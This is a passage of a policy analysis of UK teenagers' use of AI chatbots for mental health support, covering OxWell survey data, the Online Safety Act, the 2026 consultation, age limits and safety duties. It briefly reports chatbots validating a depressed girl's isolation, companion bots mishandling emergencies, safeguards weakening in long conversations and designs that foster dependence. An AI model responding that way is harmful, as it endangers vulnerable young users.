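| Make research on benefits and harms a priority | Helpfulness is only one part of the quality of support | None, since OxWell measured neither symptoms over time nor harm |

The second recommendation is the easiest to act on, and it makes sense even if chatbots turn out to be useless. A GP who learns that a patient has asked ChatGPT about her medication can correct any mistakes. Few patients are likely to mention it unprompted, since most young American users had told nobody.

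Nearly half of OxWell's chatbot users also had formal help, so health and social care staff had a chance to ask about their chatbot use. Asking takes only a few seconds, though most students in formal care would have answered no. About 2,170 of the students had support from a GP, and 305 of the chatbot users had formal help of any kind, so at most about one in seven students in formal care had used AI for support.

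Doctors can't reach the 109 students who had turned only to online sources, and neither can teachers who wait for students to ask for help. A lesson for the whole class would reach them, although a class of 30 would have fewer than one chatbot user on average.

Some professionals may not be ready for these conversations. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, published a think piece based on a November 2025 meeting of experts in mental health, AI and youth advocacy. It calls for training in AI and data privacy across mental health care. It also notes that over half of counsellors are over 50, though age is weak evidence that they don't understand chatbots. Researchers at Kingston are studying what counsellors know.

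### Does the Online Safety Act cover chatbots?

The main UK law on children's safety online is the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. It applies to certain types of service and has no separate category for chatbots. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or can generate pornography.

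A companion service where users create characters for one another counts as a user-to-user service, like social media, according to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*. Oddly, a companion app with a single character designed by the company and no web search could fall outside the Act, even if it had exactly the same conversation with a teenager.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot can search the web, so the Act should cover them. Services it covers must protect children from harmful content, such as instructions for an eating disorder. But a chatbot often answers a question about feelings without searching. A member of the House of Lords asked how the Act applied to such conversations. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied in November 2025 that the Act regulates chatbots that let users share content or that search live websites, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025).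 Her answer doesn't make clear whether the Act covers every reply from those chatbots.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood says in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) that the Act generally doesn't cover images and videos a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic. If the same is true of text, the Act might not cover a boy's conversation with ChatGPT about a panic attack, but would cover his web search for a local counsellor in the same chat.

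Parliament passed two Acts in April 2026 that give ministers powers to close such gaps. The Crime and Policing Act lets them extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can produce AI content, but only to deal with illegal content or serious crimes. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers make services keep out children below a certain age, block particular features for them or limit their time on the service.

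Stephenson Harwood points out that chatbots can also produce content that is dangerous but legal. In one of the safety tests, nine of ten bots supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month. That advice was bad but not criminal, so the first power wouldn't help. Ministers could use the second to keep children away from a chatbot that gives such advice, but the firm describes that power as covering access, not the quality of advice.

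### What did the government decide in 2026?

From March to May 2026, the government consulted on children's lives online and asked, among other things, whether children should be able to use AI chatbots without restriction. It received 116,211 responses, including more than 54,000 from parents and 14,000 from children.

In June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the first decisions in a progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). The government would ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. It would also stop under-18s from using chatbots made for sexual relationships or the sexual features of other chatbots. General-purpose chatbots would otherwise have no age limit.

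The government's full response, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), followed in July. It added the compulsory breaks and a promise to work with regulators on chatbots that give children harmful, inaccurate or unverified mental health advice. The government will consider banning children from particular services if other measures fail.

| Measure | Effect on general-purpose chatbots | Position |
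|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act duties to children | Cover most of the chatbots children use | In force |
| Duties on illegal content for all other chatbots | Little, as most are already covered | Ministers have the power to make rules |
| Age limit of 18 for sexual content | Blocks sexual features, not the whole chatbot | Promised in June 2026 |
| Breaks for under-18s | Apply to all except business and customer service chatbots | Promised in July 2026 |
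| Action on mental health advice | Not yet specified | Promised in July 2026 |
| Social media ban for under-16s | None on separate apps such as ChatGPT | Planned for spring 2027 |

Keir Starmer's government, which made these decisions, has since left office, but the plans seem to have survived. Lisa Nandy, the minister now responsible, told MPs in September that the social media ban was on track for spring 2027 (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works*). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated later that month, still includes the breaks for chatbot users.

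#### Could the social media ban affect chatbot use?

The social media ban for under-16s will cover platforms whose purpose is social interaction, where users post material and algorithms help decide what they see. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) names Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X. ChatGPT doesn't fit that description, but children who lose Snapchat will presumably also lose its built-in chatbot, My AI.

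The ban could therefore push some teenagers towards separate chatbots. In OxWell, 12% of students had turned to social media for mental health support, and 2.7% had turned to AI. If one in ten of the students who had used social media switched to a chatbot, the share using AI could rise to as much as 3.9%. When the government opened the consultation, it acknowledged warnings from children's charities that a blanket ban might drive children to less regulated parts of the internet (UK Government's *Landmark consultation seeks views on major measures to protect children*).

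The Wellcome Trust will fund independent studies of how the ban affects the mental health of tens of thousands of teenagers. If the researchers ask about chatbots before and after the ban starts, they could find out whether this happens.

### When does a chatbot become a medical device?

The UK's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), can act against chatbots whose makers say they diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. As in the US, much depends on what the maker claims. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker claims no medical use would normally fall outside the MHRA's remit, even if thousands of teenagers ask it about their depression.

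The Nuffield Foundation argues that any product people can use as therapeutic support should face the same scrutiny and standards. Under the current rules, a company that builds a therapy tool and tests it properly may, perversely, face more regulation than one whose untested chatbot gives similar advice. But "can use" is too broad a test, because teenagers can also use a diary app or a search engine for comfort, and few people would want to license those as medical devices. A narrower rule could apply to chatbots that people often ask about mental health, whatever their makers say they are for.

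The MHRA is reviewing how the UK should regulate AI in healthcare, and the government expected it to respond to recommendations before the end of 2026.

In the June statement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that AI chatbots must not replace trained professionals, and that anyone struggling with their mental health should talk to a professional, friend or relative. It also said that the NHS uses some AI tools alongside clinical care, and that such tools need checks on safety, effectiveness, ethics and data protection before use. A mental health strategy due in late 2026 was to explain how chatbots could fit into care.

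Most of the chatbot users in the OxWell survey were already following the advice to talk to someone, at least in part. The advice is least useful to students who have nobody they trust or have been waiting months for an appointment.

### What can schools do?

The Department for Education is setting safeguards for AI in schools that cover pupils' wellbeing, safety and cognitive development. The government also wants schools to use carefully designed AI tutors. Safeguards for a school's own tools can prevent an AI maths tutor from giving bad advice to a pupil who mentions self-harm, but they don't protect a pupil who uses ChatGPT on her phone at home.

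The government plans to change the curriculum to teach more about online life, and to add advice for parents about chatbots to its Kids Online Safety Hub. A separate project called Keep SMART on AI, whose partners include the children's charity NSPCC, was due to send materials to schools across the UK in autumn 2026. The materials cover how to protect personal data, recognise AI-generated content and decide when to speak to a safe adult.

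Internet Matters' *Social media age restrictions for families* (2026) also asks for practical support for families and for further action on chatbots. Parents and teachers can't be expected to make up for a chatbot that responds badly to a hint about suicide.

The survey gives schools a reason to teach all students about chatbots, not only those who seem vulnerable. No single profile fits most chatbot users, and most teenagers now use chatbots for something, so a student who has only used one for homework may later ask it about a panic attack. Lessons could also explain when a school counsellor would tell parents what a student has said, because not knowing this may put some students off asking for help.

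### Should chatbots have a minimum age?

Over 90% of the parents who responded to the consultation supported a minimum age for chatbots. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, argues for compulsory age checks even though OpenAI now has a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. New York's new law requires chatbots to check users' ages, restricts the features available to under-18s, and stops chatbots from posing as companions to children, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026).

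Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that blanket bans and age verification have not worked for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

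A ban on general-purpose chatbots would take away a source of support that 324 OxWell students had found helpful. Most of them probably had other support, but 52 users had none. Some might confide in a parent instead, but others might not confide in anyone. A ban would also affect Asian students disproportionately, because they were more likely than White students to use AI for support and to find it helpful.

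Many children would get around a ban. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites research by Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted to bypassing age checks, most often by giving a false date of birth or using someone else's account. A 14-year-old who did this could use the adult version of ChatGPT, without the protections designed for teenagers.

If chatbots sometimes make a suicidal teenager more likely to die, hundreds of pleasant conversations about exam stress don't make up for it, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on how many students were satisfied. But nobody yet knows whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide overall, so a ban could also lead to deaths. The evidence is stronger for restricting particular services, which the government has kept open as an option. In tests with simulated teenagers, companion chatbots handled emergencies far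 worse than general-purpose ones.

### Making chatbots safer

Several British organisations focus on how companies design chatbots. The Mental Health Foundation told the consultation that companies can design unlicensed chatbots to make users dependent and keep them coming back. The Royal College of Psychiatrists sees particular risks in chatbots that seem authoritative, human or emotionally responsive. The Children's Commissioner for England, who speaks up for children, has welcomed the plan to close the legal loophole for chatbots.

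Unlike a ban, safety duties would let students keep a source of support they value while requiring companies to improve it. They would also protect students who use AI alone. But it is difficult to decide what companies must do. Requiring chatbots to show a helpline number would be easy to enforce, but they already do this fairly often, and teenagers may ignore the number. Requiring them to recognise hints of suicidal thoughts would address a known weakness, but compliance would be much harder to test.

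Compulsory breaks are easy to check. They could help with emotional dependence and with long conversations, in which chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken, but they would do little for a student who asks for advice twice a year. A badly timed break could also interrupt a teenager who has just disclosed a plan to kill themselves.

An expert panel will advise on how long and how frequent the breaks should be. The government tested three kinds of social media limit with about 300 teenagers before choosing a default overnight curfew, but those trials did not cover chatbots. A similar trial of chatbot breaks would show whether they lead teenagers to talk to someone else, switch to another chatbot or wait for the break to end.

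### More help from people

The National Youth Agency, a charity for youth work in England, is most concerned about teenagers whose main or only source of support is a chatbot. The Nuffield Foundation argues that young people should still be able to choose between human services, because good mental health care depends on finding the right person to work with.

The OxWell results partly support this position, since most chatbot users wanted more help. But nearly half of them already had formal help, so more appointments of the same kind might not satisfy them. Extra services also reach only those who come forward, and some students may have used only AI because they didn't want to talk to anyone.

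More services and safer chatbots would meet different needs, since a new counsellor can't be on call for every student at midnight and even a safer chatbot can't visit a child at home. They compete only for money and political attention, and companies would bear most of the cost of making their chatbots safer.

### What do young people ask for?

Most of the young people who responded to the consultation wanted limits on chatbots.

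| View | Share of young people who agreed |
|---|---|
| Chatbots should have restrictions on what they can do | 74% |
| Chatbots that mimic friendship carry particular risks | 68% |
| Chatbots should have a minimum age | 66% |
| Features that encourage longer conversations need restrictions | 59% |

These results have two main weaknesses. People chose whether to take part, and those with strong views were probably more likely to respond. The chatbot questions also seem to have gone to 16- to 21-year-olds, many of whom would be too old for an age limit to affect them. Few OxWell students were that old, and a 13-year-old might feel differently about losing ChatGPT.

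In the same consultation, 18% of 16- to 21-year-olds said young people see chatbots as a source of emotional or mental health support. This figure measures how they think young people view chatbots, not their own use, so it doesn't show that use has grown from OxWell's 2.7%.

The Nuffield Foundation found that some young people valued a place to talk without judgement and saw chatbots as a step towards human help. Others intended to reject generative AI altogether for ethical, environmental or privacy reasons. Some worried that instant replies would give people unrealistic expectations of their friends. A 15-year-old with dyslexia told the National Youth Agency that her self-esteem would suffer without a chatbot to help her. She was talking about learning rather than therapy, but banning the whole product would remove both uses.

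Some of the proposed protections are hard to reconcile with young people's wishes, most of all over privacy. Many young people feel that technology already watches everything they do. An alert to a parent could save one child's life, but the possibility of an alert might stop another from mentioning suicidal thoughts. Companies could at least tell teenagers in advance what will trigger an alert and who will receive it, just as a good counsellor explains the limits of confidentiality.

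### How urgent is it?

If OxWell's rate applied to all 3.67 million pupils in England's state secondary schools, about 100,000 of them would have used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the year to spring 2025. About 8,000 of those would have had no other support. These are rough estimates.

The government plans to introduce its remaining regulations by July 2027, more than two years after most students answered the survey. Use may have doubled by then, and the chatbots will have changed. Ministers therefore have good reason to write rules about how any chatbot, including new models, should respond to a distressed child, rather than rules tied to the faults of the models that OxWell students used. Doctors, counsellors and teachers can start asking young people about chatbots now.
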